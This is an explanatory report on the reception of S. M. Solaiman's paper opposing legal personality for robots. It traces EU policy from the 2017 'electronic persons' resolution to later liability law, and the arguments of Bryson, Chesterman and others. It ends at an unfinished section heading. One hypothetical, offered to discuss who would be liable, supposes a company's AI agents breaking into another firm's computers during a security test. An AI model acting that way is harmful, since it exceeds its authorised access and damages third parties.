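# The reception of S. M. Solaiman's paper on legal personality for robots

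## What did Solaiman argue?

Legal personality, or legal personhood, is the legal status of being able to hold rights and bear duties. Whoever has it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Cars and hammers lack it and can only be owned. Human beings are natural persons. Legal systems also give the status to non-human entities, called juridical persons. The most familiar is the company, which can owe a debt in its own name that its shareholders do not normally owe. The legal theorist Visa Kurki writes in *Legal Personhood* that people most often understand legal persons as beings that hold rights or duties, or that can at least hold rights. Countries differ on which entities qualify. Some Hindu idols, for instance, are legal persons in India but not in the United Kingdom.

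Legal writers have debated for decades whether robots should have legal personality. In *Legal personality of robots, corporations, idols and chimpanzees* (2017), S. M. Solaiman, a legal scholar at the University of Wollongong in Australia, argued that they should not. The article went online on 14 November 2016, three months before the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making some robots "electronic persons".

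Solaiman opens the article with accidents, citing 26 deaths from robot malfunctions in the United States over thirty years and a study that linked surgical robots to at least 144 deaths there between 2000 and 2013. The article also cites 77 "fatal" British accidents in 2005, but "fatal" looks like a slip, because Solaiman's companion article, *Corporate Manslaughter by Industrial Robots at Work* (2016), gives the same number simply as accidents. Somebody has to be responsible for such harm, and the candidates are the manufacturer, the employer and the machine. According to Solaiman, supporters of robot personality want to free makers and users from liability, and they rely mainly on an analogy between robots and companies. Much of the article is therefore about why companies are legal persons.

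### The test

Solaiman sets moral personality aside and bases a test for legal personality on older jurisprudence, most of it from the early twentieth century. The test starts from the premise that every right has a corresponding duty. If the state compels P to do something for Q, then Q has a right, P has a duty, and the two stand in a legal relation. According to the American jurist Arthur Corbin, the holder of a right should be able to answer "What must another do for me?", and the bearer of a duty "What must I do for another?" Solaiman infers that both must be aware of what others owe them, what they owe others, and the sanction for disobedience. Using a right also requires a conscious choice, since its holder may leave it unused.

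The authorities Solaiman cites differ somewhat on the role of the will in legal personality. John Chipman Gray held that nobody can be a legal person without a will to exercise rights, but that bearing a duty does not require a will. Arthur Machen focused on duties and asked whether the law can give the entity commands, which only a rational being could understand and follow. Solaiman draws three attributes from this literature, which together form what this report calls the capacity test. A person must be capable of being a subject of law, a subject of law must be able to exercise rights and perform duties, and enjoying rights requires awareness and choice.

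In the conclusion, Solaiman reduces the three attributes to one, writing that the capability of rights and duties is the "sole attribute" that courts consider. This wording omits awareness and choice, although the earlier analysis had already made them part of what it means to exercise a right. The claim applies only where no statute defines who is a person, and a legislature remains free to decide otherwise.

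### Companies, idols, chimpanzees and robots

On Solaiman's account, a company passes this test because the law imputes to it the attributes of its people, although the company itself cannot understand commands or act without human agents. Solaiman reviews three theories of what a company is: a fiction created by law, a mere aggregate of the people in it, or a real entity that exists before the state recognises it. Solaiman reports that the real-entity theory prevails and that the aggregate theory is largely redundant, yet this explanation of company personality is closer to the aggregate theory. When the law commands a company, the command in substance goes to the people who run it. When a court fines a company, the shareholders bear the loss, just as they receive the profits. In criminal cases, the English courts impute to the company both the act and the guilty mind of its senior executives,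 its "directing mind and will", under a doctrine the House of Lords set out in *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972). Judges can also set aside the company's separate personality to reach the people behind it (veil piercing).

Solaiman applies the same reasoning to idols. *Mullick v Mullick* (1925) was a dispute over the control and worship of a Hindu family's idol. The Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for British India, held that the idol was a "juristic entity" with power to sue, not merely a chattel, and that land could be held in trust for it. The judges compared the person in charge of the idol, who looks after its interests and expresses its will, to the manager of an infant heir's estate. Solaiman concludes that the idol's rights and duties are really those of its managers.

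Chimpanzees have no such managers in law, and American courts have considered them on their own merits. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaigning organisation, asked New York judges for writs of habeas corpus, which courts use to test whether a detention is lawful. In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2014), which concerned a chimpanzee named Tommy, an appeal court refused. A later ruling, *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2017), quotes the earlier court's reason that chimpanzees, unlike human beings, "cannot bear any legal duties" or answer in law for their actions. The passage that Solaiman presents as the holding has different wording but the same meaning. The first *Lavery* court did not dispute that chimpanzees have considerable cognitive and social abilities, but treated those abilities as irrelevant.

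The second case, *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley* (2015), involved two chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo, in a laboratory at Stony Brook University. Expert witnesses said that chimpanzees share almost 99 per cent of their DNA with humans, recognise themselves in mirrors and show empathy, but Justice Barbara Jaffe refused the writ. Solaiman calls this a landmark judgment of the Supreme Court of New York and relies on it heavily as proof that autonomy and self-awareness are not enough for legal personhood. The judgment carries less authority than this suggests. New York's Supreme Court is a trial court despite its name, as Davis (2025), a lawyer for the losing side, points out, and Jaffe followed *Lavery* because it bound her. She added that efforts to extend rights to chimpanzees may "some day" succeed, which Solaiman does not quote. The chimpanzee argument therefore depends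 mainly on *Lavery*.

Solaiman turns to robots last and lists five abilities that writers ascribe to machines with artificial intelligence: communication, knowledge of themselves, knowledge of the outside world, some intentionality and some creativity. Solaiman argues that none of these can settle whether robots should be legal persons, because the chimpanzees in *Stanley* had comparable qualities and lost. The test is whether an entity is capable of having rights and duties, and Solaiman finds this capability missing in "human-made products with limited self-control as programmed to date". Solaiman also notes that robots, unlike companies, are not made up of humans.

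| Entity | Capacity of its own | Humans who supply the capacity | Solaiman's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | Owners and managers | Person |
| Hindu idol | None | Its manager or guardian | Person in some countries |
| Chimpanzee | Acts by its own will, but cannot bear legal duties | None | Not a person |
| Robot | Limited, programmed self-control; cannot bear legal duties | None | Not a person at this stage |

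Solaiman excludes human beings from the inquiry, so they do not appear in the table. The exclusion covers infants, whom the article lists as a separate class of legal person.

### Two arguments against robots

Solaiman does not separate the two arguments behind the robot's double failure. The first is the capacity test, whose result could change as machines improve. The second, which may be called the composition argument, is that companies and idols qualify because the humans behind them supply the capacities, whereas humans build robots without becoming part of them. On this point, Solaiman writes, machines "differ absolutely from corporations". This difference does not depend on a machine's abilities, so better engineering would not affect it.

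The composition argument is permanently effective against the analogy with companies, but it only rules out legal personality that derives from the people behind an entity. A human adult needs nobody behind them to be a person, and neither would a robot that could itself follow a legal command, decide whether to use a right and answer for a breach. The argument therefore leaves open whether some future machine might qualify on its own account.

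Solaiman also objects, more briefly, that robots are artefacts and therefore objects of law, not subjects. Solaiman acknowledges that an idol is an artefact too, but replies that it differs because it is a juristic person, which comes close to restating the conclusion. The distinction therefore has to depend on the idol's human manager, which leads back to the question of composition.

In the abstract, Solaiman calls robots "ineligible" to be persons, without qualification. In the body of the article, Solaiman limits the claim to the present, writing that robots are "yet to be competent" to have independent personality, that a move to obtain it will arguably fail "at this stage", and that they do not "as yet" meet the requirements. The article's subject is also narrower than its title suggests. Solaiman writes mainly about industrial robots that exercise some self-control within their programming,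 and considers fully autonomous machines "a long way off". Citing the article for the view that no artificial system could ever be a legal person therefore overstates its argument.

### Replies to Hallevy, Solum and Vladeck

Solaiman spends most effort on Gabriel Hallevy, who wanted to apply criminal law to AI. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, proposed three models. Under the first, a human commits the offence using the machine as an innocent instrument. Under the second, a human is liable for an offence that was a natural and probable consequence of making or using the machine. Under the third, the machine itself is liable, and only this model requires a robot capable of being a defendant. Hallevy defends it by comparing robots to companies, asking "What else is needed?" when the law already punishes companies, which have no soul either.

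Solaiman answers with the composition argument that punishing a company means punishing its managers and owners, and there is nobody in that position inside a robot. Solaiman adds that Hallevy recommends criminal liability but justifies the legal personality it requires only by a "superficial comparison" with companies. This is the most persuasive of the three replies, because it addresses the analogy Hallevy chose. Solaiman does not examine whether a robot could have the physical and mental elements of a crime, but cites other critics who doubt it and promises to return to Hallevy's claims in a separate work, which does not seem to have appeared. In the companion article on manslaughter, Solaiman expressly leaves personality to the present paper and never mentions Hallevy. A second companion, *Liability for industrial manslaughter caused by robots under statutory laws in Australia* (2017),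 is about Australian legislation.

Lawrence Solum, an American legal theorist, asked in 1992 whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit, and whether it could hold constitutional rights. He considered the objections that such a system could not bear responsibility or exercise judgment, is not human, lacks something essential, and ought to be property. He reached no firm verdict, and Solaiman reads him as favouring a "borderline status". But Solum said there would be very good reason to treat an AI as a person if it behaved in the right way and cognitive science found that its underlying processes resembled those of the human mind. Solaiman replies that the court in *Stanley* heard this kind of evidence about chimpanzees and was not persuaded.

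That reply is weaker than the one to Hallevy. The chimpanzees in *Lavery* lost because they could not bear duties, and a trustee's work consists largely of duties. An AI that performed those duties competently would differ from the chimpanzees on the point that decided the case. Jaffe's remark that the law currently sorts entities into persons and things on an "all-or-nothing" basis supports Solaiman better, because it counts against any halfway status, at least until a court or legislature creates one.

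In 2014, David Vladeck proposed legal personality in civil law for machines that might one day act with full autonomy. Such a machine would be a principal in its own right, responsible for the damage it caused, and would carry insurance to which its owner and others contributed. Solaiman calls the scheme "self-conflicting" and asks why other persons should pay the premiums if the robot is a separate person. A company, by contrast, pays for its own insurance, and the humans who make it up act for it. Solaiman also cites Andrea Bertolini, a scholar of robot liability, who argues that personality changes little if the same people or companies must bear the cost anyway, unless the robot earns revenue. Solaiman does not pursue this exception, though a robot with income could in principle pay its own premiums.

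### Who should pay instead

Solaiman proposes compensating victims without creating a new kind of legal person. The humans and companies that supplied or used a faulty robot should be liable, according to the cause of the harm and their part in it. Where nobody can find any fault or scientific explanation, compulsory insurance should compensate the victim. In the companion article, Solaiman argues that claims over deaths at work should go first against the employer, which has primary responsibility for its workers' safety. The employer should then pursue the manufacturer if the machine was defective.

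This reflects a concern with deterrence. Fear of liability makes people take care, and Solaiman worries that a robot with legal personality would shield them from it. In the companion article, Solaiman uses an argument from the legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo to explain more exactly how this could happen: a robot does not break the chain of causation between a human's conduct and a death so long as the law does not regard it as a person who can do so. If the robot had legal personality, a negligent employer may have a new defence.

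In the companion article, Solaiman acknowledges that denying robots legal personality does not by itself make the responsible company criminally liable. Under the common law, a company commits manslaughter only through its directing mind, but lower-ranking staff often handle the training, maintenance and supervision that make a robot safe. In a 1995 Australian case, *R v AC Hatrick Chemicals*, the company was not convicted because the plant engineer and plant manager were not its directing mind and their conduct was not grossly negligent. Solaiman therefore calls for a corporate manslaughter statute in New South Wales.

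## What did the European Parliament propose, and what became of it?

### The resolution of February 2017

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a directive on robots and civil liability. The request became famous for one item in a list, paragraph 59(f) of the Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). There, members asked the Commission to consider giving robots a legal status of their own "in the long run". Under it, the most advanced autonomous machines, if no others, would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

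The resolution was not binding. EUbusiness reported before the vote that the Commission would not have to propose a law but would have to give reasons if it refused. In paragraph 59, the Parliament asked the Commission only to examine "all possible legal solutions" when it assessed the impact of a future law. According to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), Mady Delvaux, who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, said it was meant to start a discussion about liability. She did not present electronic personality as the best solution.

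The Parliament was concerned about a possible gap in the law. Existing rules could hold a person liable if they should have foreseen and avoided a robot's harmful behaviour, and product liability covered manufacturing defects that the victim could prove. Members feared that neither would be enough for a robot that learned from its own experience and behaved unpredictably, because the victim might not be able to identify anyone who had to pay. They defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without outside control, and called this autonomy "purely technological". Their reasoning therefore does not depend on whether a robot is aware of its duties or chooses to use its rights, which are the criteria in Solaiman's capacity test.

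The other five items in paragraph 59 concern money. They are:

- compulsory insurance, which producers or owners would take out;
- a compensation fund, which would do more than cover uninsured damage;
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly insure the robot;
- a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot;
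- a public register linking each robot to its fund by an individual number.

Together, these measures would link an identifiable sum of money to a numbered robot. This would give a victim much of what an electronic person could offer, although the robot itself would not be the debtor.

Elsewhere in the resolution, the Parliament preferred human liability. Paragraph 56 states that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". The annex, which sets out what the directive should contain, calls for compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund but does not mention electronic persons.

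Solaiman's article had been online for three months when the Parliament adopted its text, so it cannot be a reply to it. Both recommend compulsory insurance. Solaiman would use it where nobody can find a fault or a scientific explanation, while the Parliament wanted it to take account of every potentially responsible party in the chain. Solaiman would probably have opposed the limited-liability option, because it weakens deterrence.

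### The open letter of 2018

The best-known opposition came from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois and a member of the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research centre. In her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), she warned that the Commission was drafting a strategy on AI and robotics that might include legal personality. Euronews (2018) reported on 13 April that more than 150 experts had signed the letter. Gizmodo counted 156 from 14 countries, including the robotics researchers Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila. The letter had 220 signatories when UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduced it, and 257 by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018).

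The signatories supported European rules on robots but rejected paragraph 59(f). They denied that liability for damage by self-learning robots would be impossible to prove. They thought this claim overestimated even the most advanced machines and reflected a picture of robots distorted by science fiction. This part of their letter concerned the technology of 2018 and loses force as machines improve. In the legal part, which does not depend on the technology in the same way, they considered three existing models for a robot's status and rejected them all.

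The signatories argued that a robot given legal personality on the model of the natural person would hold human rights, including rights to dignity, pay and citizenship. This would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. They rejected the model of the legal entity, such as a company, because it requires "human persons behind the legal person to represent and direct it", and a robot has none. They thought the last model, the trust, was too complex, and objected that it would leave liability unresolved and still need a human trustee in the last resort.

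The signatories' objection to the legal-entity model is close to Solaiman's argument that a company is composed of humans, while a robot is only built by them. But Solaiman asks who ultimately receives the law's commands and pays the company's fines, whereas the signatories ask who represents and directs the entity. Their objection is easier to meet, because a legislature could appoint a human representative for a robot. Hindu idols in India already have one, although they are not composed of humans either, and Solaiman accepts this as sufficient in their case. Appointing a representative would not solve the Parliament's problem, however, since somebody would still have to provide the money for compensation.

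The human-rights objection is the weakest of the three. It rests on the letter's assumption that a legal status based on the natural person must carry all the human rights that EU law guarantees. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, Chesterman (2020) suggested that this may be an example of the "android fallacy", Neil Richards and William Smart's term for treating AI systems as if they were human. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who also opposes AI personality for the foreseeable future, notes that legal persons need not have the same rights and duties. Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights without obligations, and American companies have no right against self-incrimination. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that the argument was "circular and nonsensical" because it amounted to saying that human rights for robots would violate human rights.

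These criticisms seem right, and the resolution's wording supports them. The Parliament had suggested a specific status with a duty to pay for damage, which is very different from the legal status of a natural person.

Other critics raised practical difficulties. At a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018, Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to give robots legal personality, because an entirely new EU regime of civil law would be hard to create. A participant who wrote about the seminar on the RENFORCE Blog also doubted the Parliament's definition of autonomy, since even a simple computer simulation can be said to take decisions, and every robot is subject to outside influence because somebody built it. Kate Darling, an expert in robot ethics who had not signed the letter, told Gizmodo that electronic personality would set the wrong incentives for manufacturers, which is also Solaiman's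 worry about deterrence.

### The expert group of 2019

The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018 without proposing electronic persons. An independent group set up by the Commission, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, then examined the question in more detail in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). The group concluded that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. It reasoned that existing persons can generally be held liable for the harm these systems cause, and that where they cannot, new laws directed at individuals would work better than creating a new kind of legal person.

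The experts reached the same conclusion as Solaiman for a different reason. They accepted that a legislature could in theory create a person with obligations and no rights, and they did not ask whether a machine could understand a duty. They objected that such a person would be useless without assets, because civil liability is paid in money. Someone would have to fund the robot, and the sum provided would cap liability. Victims with larger losses would then try to reach the people behind the robot by "piercing the electronic veil", as claimants already try to do with companies.

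The group illustrated this with a fully autonomous car that is itself liable for accidents. The experts asked who would pay its insurance premiums or give it assets, much as Solaiman had asked about Vladeck's insurance scheme. If the car's money falls short, victims have a strong incentive to pursue whoever benefits from the car. If the money matches what victims would receive under existing rules, personality is "a mere formality".

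This is a stronger argument against electronic personality than anything in the open letter, because it would apply equally to a much more capable machine. It holds only if a cap on liability is undesirable. A supporter could reply that company law deliberately caps investors' liability, which Chesterman notes is usually justified as a way to encourage investment and entrepreneurship. The Parliament had also listed limited liability as an option. However, Chesterman expects that producers and users would be more likely to benefit from such an arrangement, because it would shield them from some or all of their liability.

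The experts recommended strict liability (liability without proof of fault) rather than personality. It would apply to operators of technology that may typically cause significant harm, for example in public spaces. The operator is whoever benefits from the technology and controls its risk. For a self-driving car, this could be the owner who decides on the journeys or the company that continuously updates the software, whichever has more control. The experts said producers should be liable for defects, including defects from later updates under their control. Compulsory insurance and compensation funds would help where the liable party could not pay.

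The group was more hesitant about stationary industrial robots, which are close to Solaiman's main subject. It doubted that strict liability suited them, because they work in confined spaces and compensation schemes already cover factory staff. The experts also limited their conclusion to liability and took no position on whether an AI might one day sit on a company's board.

None of these texts shows that Solaiman influenced European policy. The 2017 resolution does not cite the article, and the open letter names no scholars. The expert group's section on legal personality cites Solum, Pagallo and the open letter, among others, but not Solaiman. The texts agree with Solaiman to varying degrees, and the expert group does so for largely different reasons.

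### Liability law since 2020

The Parliament soon moved away from its suggestion. In April 2020, a draft report on intellectual property, which Chesterman describes, opposed any kind of personality for AI and proposed that copyright in AI-generated works belong to the person who lawfully prepares and publishes them. In October, members stated in the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) that it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality, because harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. They asked the Commission for a regulation on claims against operators, with strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk systems. The European Parliament recorded 626 votes in favour, 25 against and 40 abstentions.

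In September 2022, the Commission took a narrower approach and proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. European law therefore has no special rules for fault-based claims over AI, which national law still governs.

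The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, did become law. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and replaces the 1985 directive, which the Parliament had considered inadequate for robots that learn. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being at fault, and a court can presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules address part of the gap that worried the Parliament in 2017, but they still treat the machine as a product and hold a human or a company liable.

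Some American states have ruled out AI personality by statute. Idaho's 2022 law also covers animals, natural features and inanimate objects. In 2024, Utah prohibited its governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Solaiman's test applies only where no statute decides who is a person, so a robot's capacities do not matter under these laws.

If a machine has no legal personality, a claim for harm it causes has to be brought against a human or a company. Suppose a company's AI agents broke into another firm's computers during a security test. The victim would sue the company, as Solaiman would have wanted. The company might reply that it could not have foreseen the break-in, and the Parliament had expected the traditional rules to fail for autonomous machines on this question of foreseeability.

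## How have opponents of AI personality used the paper?

### Bryson and the argument from suffering

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, praised the article on her blog in December 2016, about a month after it went online. She and Solaiman were already on the same side, and the article's conclusion quotes her twice, once for the view that calling a robot a moral agent is "an abrogation of our own responsibility". Bryson called the article brilliant and credited it with an argument she had been making in recent talks, that a well-designed machine cannot suffer in any coherent sense and so cannot be a legal person. She wrote that she had been making the argument "for some months", so unless she had seen a draft, she was probably using some version of it before the article appeared.

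Bryson argues that a system of justice needs means of redress and coercion. A legal person must therefore know its rights and be able to assert them, and it must care about penalties such as the loss of time or social status. Animals can suffer but cannot understand or argue for their rights. Bryson is willing to define "know" and "assert" so that a machine could do both, but she denies that a well-designed machine could suffer.

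Bryson's reason is that good designers build AI in modules, and engineers could isolate and take out anything they put into a modular system. She and her students had built systems of emotions for machines, and she does not mind calling a robot depressed if a variable inhibits its behaviour. But she takes suffering to be something so unpleasant that one would avoid it, and engineers could remove anything like that from a modular system. She allows one exception, a machine made by scanning an entire human or animal, which she regards as a kind of clone that nobody should manufacture for sale.

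Solaiman does not argue that a legal person must be able to suffer. In the nearest passage, a footnote about companies, Solaiman notes that owners "suffer" financial losses when a court winds up their company, to explain who really bears the company's punishment. Solaiman also follows Machen in holding that only rational beings capable of feeling and volition can understand the law's commands, and writes that liability works by inspiring fear. A reader could build an argument from suffering on these remarks, but Solaiman's case depends on duties and on the humans behind a company.

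Solaiman and Bryson explain the chimpanzees' defeat differently. Solaiman quotes the expert evidence in *Stanley* that chimpanzees show depression when a member of their group dies, yet attributes their defeat mainly to their inability to perform duties. Bryson attributes it to their inability to understand and argue for their rights. In a March 2017 update, she also credits Solaiman with the idea that an idol can be a person because its worshippers suffer when someone damages it, and she extends this to rivers. Solaiman does say that people can destroy an idol, but mentions this as something idols may have in common with robots, so it cannot explain why idols are persons and robots are not.

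The argument from suffering is therefore best attributed to Bryson. It has two weak points. It assumes modular design, but developers train today's large language models as a whole and cannot simply remove what a model has learned. Bryson could reply that such systems are not well designed, but then her conclusion would not cover them. The argument also counts against legal personality for companies. Bryson accepts that companies "don't really suffer" and suspects that this causes some of the trouble with treating them as persons, while Solaiman considers their personality fully justified.

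### Two lists of criteria

In her last update, in 2020, Bryson pointed readers to *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), which she had written with two law colleagues, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, in response to the European Parliament. It appeared in the same journal as Solaiman's article. *Of, for, and by the People* adopts the concept of legal personhood in Solaiman's article, which it calls an "excellent review", and summarises it "very briefly". Legal persons, in this summary, are the entities that have rights and obligations under the law. Such a person must be able to know and execute its rights as a legal agent, and must be "subject to legal sanctions ordinarily applied to humans". The article does not repeat the argument from suffering.

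These two conditions do not match the three attributes in Solaiman's capacity test:

| Requirement | Original article | Two-part summary |
|---|---|---|
| Being a subject of law | First attribute | Part of the general definition |
| Exercising rights | Second attribute | First condition |
| Performing duties | Second attribute | No separate condition |
| Awareness and choice | Third attribute | Awareness only, in the word "know" |
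| Being subject to sanctions | Discussed, but not listed as an attribute | Second condition |

Solaiman treats sanctions as part of what the bearer of a duty has to understand. Bryson and her two co-authors reformulate this as a condition that someone could enforce the sanctions. A machine might understand every legal command and still fail to meet this condition, because it has no money or anything else to lose.

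The phrase "ordinarily applied to humans" also fits companies poorly, because no court can imprison them. Solaiman notes that German law does not hold companies criminally liable, although it can fine them for regulatory offences. For Solaiman, this hardly matters, because a company's punishment falls on its people anyway.

The change greatly affects how Solaiman's article comes across. Bryson and her co-authors write that electronic persons would have to satisfy "Solaiman's second criterion", and they spend much of their own article doubting that machines could. Someone who knew Solaiman only through them would think the test was mainly about holding an entity to account.

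### Personality as a fiction

The three authors also disagree with the article they build on, without saying so. They hold that an entity's inherent characteristics do not determine whether it is a legal person, and that personality is a fiction that a legal system may grant to almost anything when this serves its purposes. One of their examples is the Bank for International Settlements, which several states set up by treaty in 1930 as a company limited by shares. In 2002, an arbitral tribunal held that the Bank was a person in international law because the states had accepted it as one. The tribunal rejected one party's objection that some of the Bank's functions were commercial.

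Bryson and her co-authors hold that it is "completely possible" to make a machine a legal person, regardless of what it can understand. Solaiman allows for this to some extent, because his capacity test applies only where no statute settles the matter, and Bryson and her co-authors are advising the legislature, which is free to write such a statute. But a legislature that accepted their theory would have no reason to apply Solaiman's test. It would ask whether the change furthers the interests of existing persons and gives effect to weighty moral rights. Where equally weighty moral rights conflict, Bryson and her co-authors would prefer those of human beings, and they admit that this is speciesism.

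They also think that personality is divisible. The International Court of Justice, asked in 1948 whether the United Nations could bring a claim against a state, answered that it could, but that its rights and duties were not the same as a state's. From this and other cases they conclude that legal personhood is "not an all-or-nothing proposition". Solaiman relies on Justice Jaffe's opposite statement in *Stanley*, and writers outside the opposition have also used this part of his article. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argue that treating some advanced AI systems as mere objects could make the law incoherent. They cite Solaiman on the division between subjects and objects of law. They also quote Jaffe as saying a sentence that is identical to Solaiman's paraphrase of her, including the British spelling of "categorised".

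Chesterman offers a way to reconcile Solaiman's claim that there is no halfway status with the claim by Bryson and her co-authors that one legal person may have far fewer rights than another. He suggests that the law either recognises a person or does not, but that the rights and duties that come with recognition lie on a spectrum.

If legal personality is divisible, part of the three authors' case becomes harder to defend. They warn that robots would have rights against humans while humans could not enforce obligations against robots. But a legislature could give a robot a duty to pay for damage and almost no rights, which is close to what the Parliament had in mind. The authors do insist that lawmakers would have to specify which rights and obligations they were granting, so their warning is strongest against a vague grant of "legal personality". To oppose a narrow grant, they need to show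 that the duty itself would be unenforceable.

### Liability shields and empty persons

Bryson and her co-authors worry most that people would abuse robots' legal personality to escape the consequences of their own conduct. If the law holds a robot responsible, someone with a risky business can have the robot run it. Courts can remedy this kind of abuse in companies by piercing the corporate veil, but Bryson and her co-authors think the remedy is unreliable. Judges use it cautiously and as an exception. The paper quotes two defenders of the practice, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who said that, like lightning, it is "rare, severe, and unprincipled".

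Their main example is the International Tin Council, an organisation that a group of states set up by treaty. By their account, the states were using the Council to corner the world tin market, and it ran up debts while the prospects looked good. Then the price of tin collapsed and the Council became insolvent. Its creditors could not sue it in the English courts, and would have gained nothing by doing so. They turned to the member states, but their contracts were with the Council. In 1989, the House of Lords found no rule in English or international law that made the members liable for its debts, so the creditors had no recourse unless the states chose to pay.

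The article contrasts this with a 1926 arbitration between Britain and the United States over claims of the Cayuga people. The Cayuga had legal personality in New York but not in international law, so the tribunal looked past the legal form to the individuals. It could do this because the treaty that gave it jurisdiction required it to apply equity. The House of Lords had no such instruction, and the Council was too unusual for existing precedents to help.

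The Tin Council is a good example of what happens when lawmakers create a new kind of person without saying who pays when it cannot. It is weaker evidence against a statute that says who pays. Parliament could make the owner of an electronic person liable for whatever the robot fails to pay, and the authors accept that lawmakers could plan for veil piercing in this way. Such a rule would answer the worry that owners could use robots to shield themselves from liability, but the robot's personality would then serve little purpose, since the victim would end up with a claim against the owner.

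Bryson and her co-authors also worry that an advanced robot might have no human directing it after its creation. A court that pierced the veil would then find nobody for the victim to pursue. Solaiman likewise stresses that no humans make up a robot, but concludes that the robot therefore has nobody from whom it could borrow the capacity for rights and duties.

They list the practical difficulties. Somebody would have to represent the robot in court. It might hire a lawyer, but it would need money to do so. The law could make its creators put funds in an account, but the money could run out. When a human cannot pay, the law has other remedies, from an apology to jail, but they think these are unavailable or useless against a robot. This last point is the weakest, because a court could order the owner to switch the machine off or change it. That might prevent further harm, though it would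 not compensate anyone.

Having money does not guarantee accountability either. The authors give the example of the United Nations. The International Court recognised in the 1940s that the UN could bring claims, but the organisation's own responsibility for its breaches was not confirmed for another half-century, and there is still no reliable procedure for suing it. An electronic person could be "accountable but empty", like the Tin Council, or well funded but hard to sue, like the UN.

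Bryson and her co-authors conclude that the law should ensure that purely synthetic entities "never become persons, either in law or fact". This is much stronger than Solaiman's claim that robots do not qualify "at this stage". It is also stronger than their own argument supports, since they concede that very careful planning might produce ways to hold robots to account.

### The Princeton workshop

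Bryson also took part in a 2017 Princeton workshop on AI personhood that led to another paper, *Appropriateness and Feasibility of Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (2018). In it, Zevenbergen, Finlayson and colleagues consider legal personhood for AI premature. They first want to know where one AI system ends and another begins, who would gain economically, and whether existing law is really insufficient. Their moral condition for personhood is that an AI be able to suffer in some form and to reason about its own existence and duties, although they add that creating a machine that can suffer may itself be immoral.

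This resembles Bryson's blog post, but Zevenbergen and colleagues credit the point about suffering to the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer, a better attribution than Solaiman. They cite Bryson, Diamantis and Grant for the danger that makers who can shift liability to the machine will test it less. They do not cite Solaiman or use the two-part summary. They take their definition of a legal person from Gray and John Salmond, two of the older jurists on whom Solaiman also relied. Their paper therefore reaches a similar conclusion independently of Solaiman's test.

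### Chesterman: states could, but should not

Chesterman cites Solaiman only once in the 2020 article, for the contrast between a company, which consists of people and acts through them, and an AI system, which people only build. The citation is accurate and uses the more durable of Solaiman's two arguments. Solaiman treats the contrast as a decisive answer to the analogy with companies, but Chesterman gives it much less weight. Chesterman mentions it just after observing that companies are legal persons despite having no soul, and then says that practical reasons could justify personality for AI, though they do not require it.

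Solaiman and Chesterman differ because they explain company personality differently. Solaiman's explanation depends on the people in the company, while Chesterman thinks the theory of the company as an aggregate of its members is the least applicable to AI. He finds that legislatures and courts mostly treat company personality as something the state grants, and a state could also grant it to an AI system. He suggests that each autonomous vehicle or medical device could have its own company if there were a real gap in liability.

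Chesterman objects that granting AI systems legal personality would do little good. He considers the supposed gaps in accountability overstated, and cites Bryson and her co-authors on the risk that people would shift their liabilities onto electronic persons. Much of what personality is meant to achieve is possible without it. Trading algorithms already conclude binding contracts on behalf of companies, and regulators can recall a dangerous product or revoke a licence without convicting the machine. A fine would deter an AI system only if it were programmed to seek profit without regard to the criminal law. There is also no obvious threshold of sophistication at which a system would qualify.

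Chesterman (2026) takes the same position six years later in *From Slaves to Synths?*, a draft book chapter on superintelligence. He writes that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He repeats the contrast between companies and AI, this time without citing Solaiman, and relies on it more heavily. The analogy, he argues, "fails in crucial respects" because people can ultimately trace a company's decisions to its agents and shareholders, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. Giving such a system personality could let humans "hide behind synthetic fronts".

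Chesterman describes several options for states. They could reserve legal personality for humans and their institutions, or ban the creation of self-aware or self-replicating machines. They could also let AI systems act for humans in limited fields such as trading and logistics, but never in their own name, so that liability stays with a human or a company. Another option is an international charter to keep national rules from diverging.

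He also writes that machines "do not suffer; they simulate response", and gives this as a reason not to grant them rights before they show consciousness. Bryson took a similar position in a 2016 post, but she thinks engineers should never build a product that could suffer. Chesterman would reconsider the legal position if a system ever demonstrated sustained consciousness, self-awareness and moral responsibility. This puts him closer to Solaiman's conclusion than Bryson and her co-authors are, although his conditions concern moral worth, which Solaiman deliberately left out of the test.

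## Where do other scholars disagree with the paper's test?

### Infants and people in a coma

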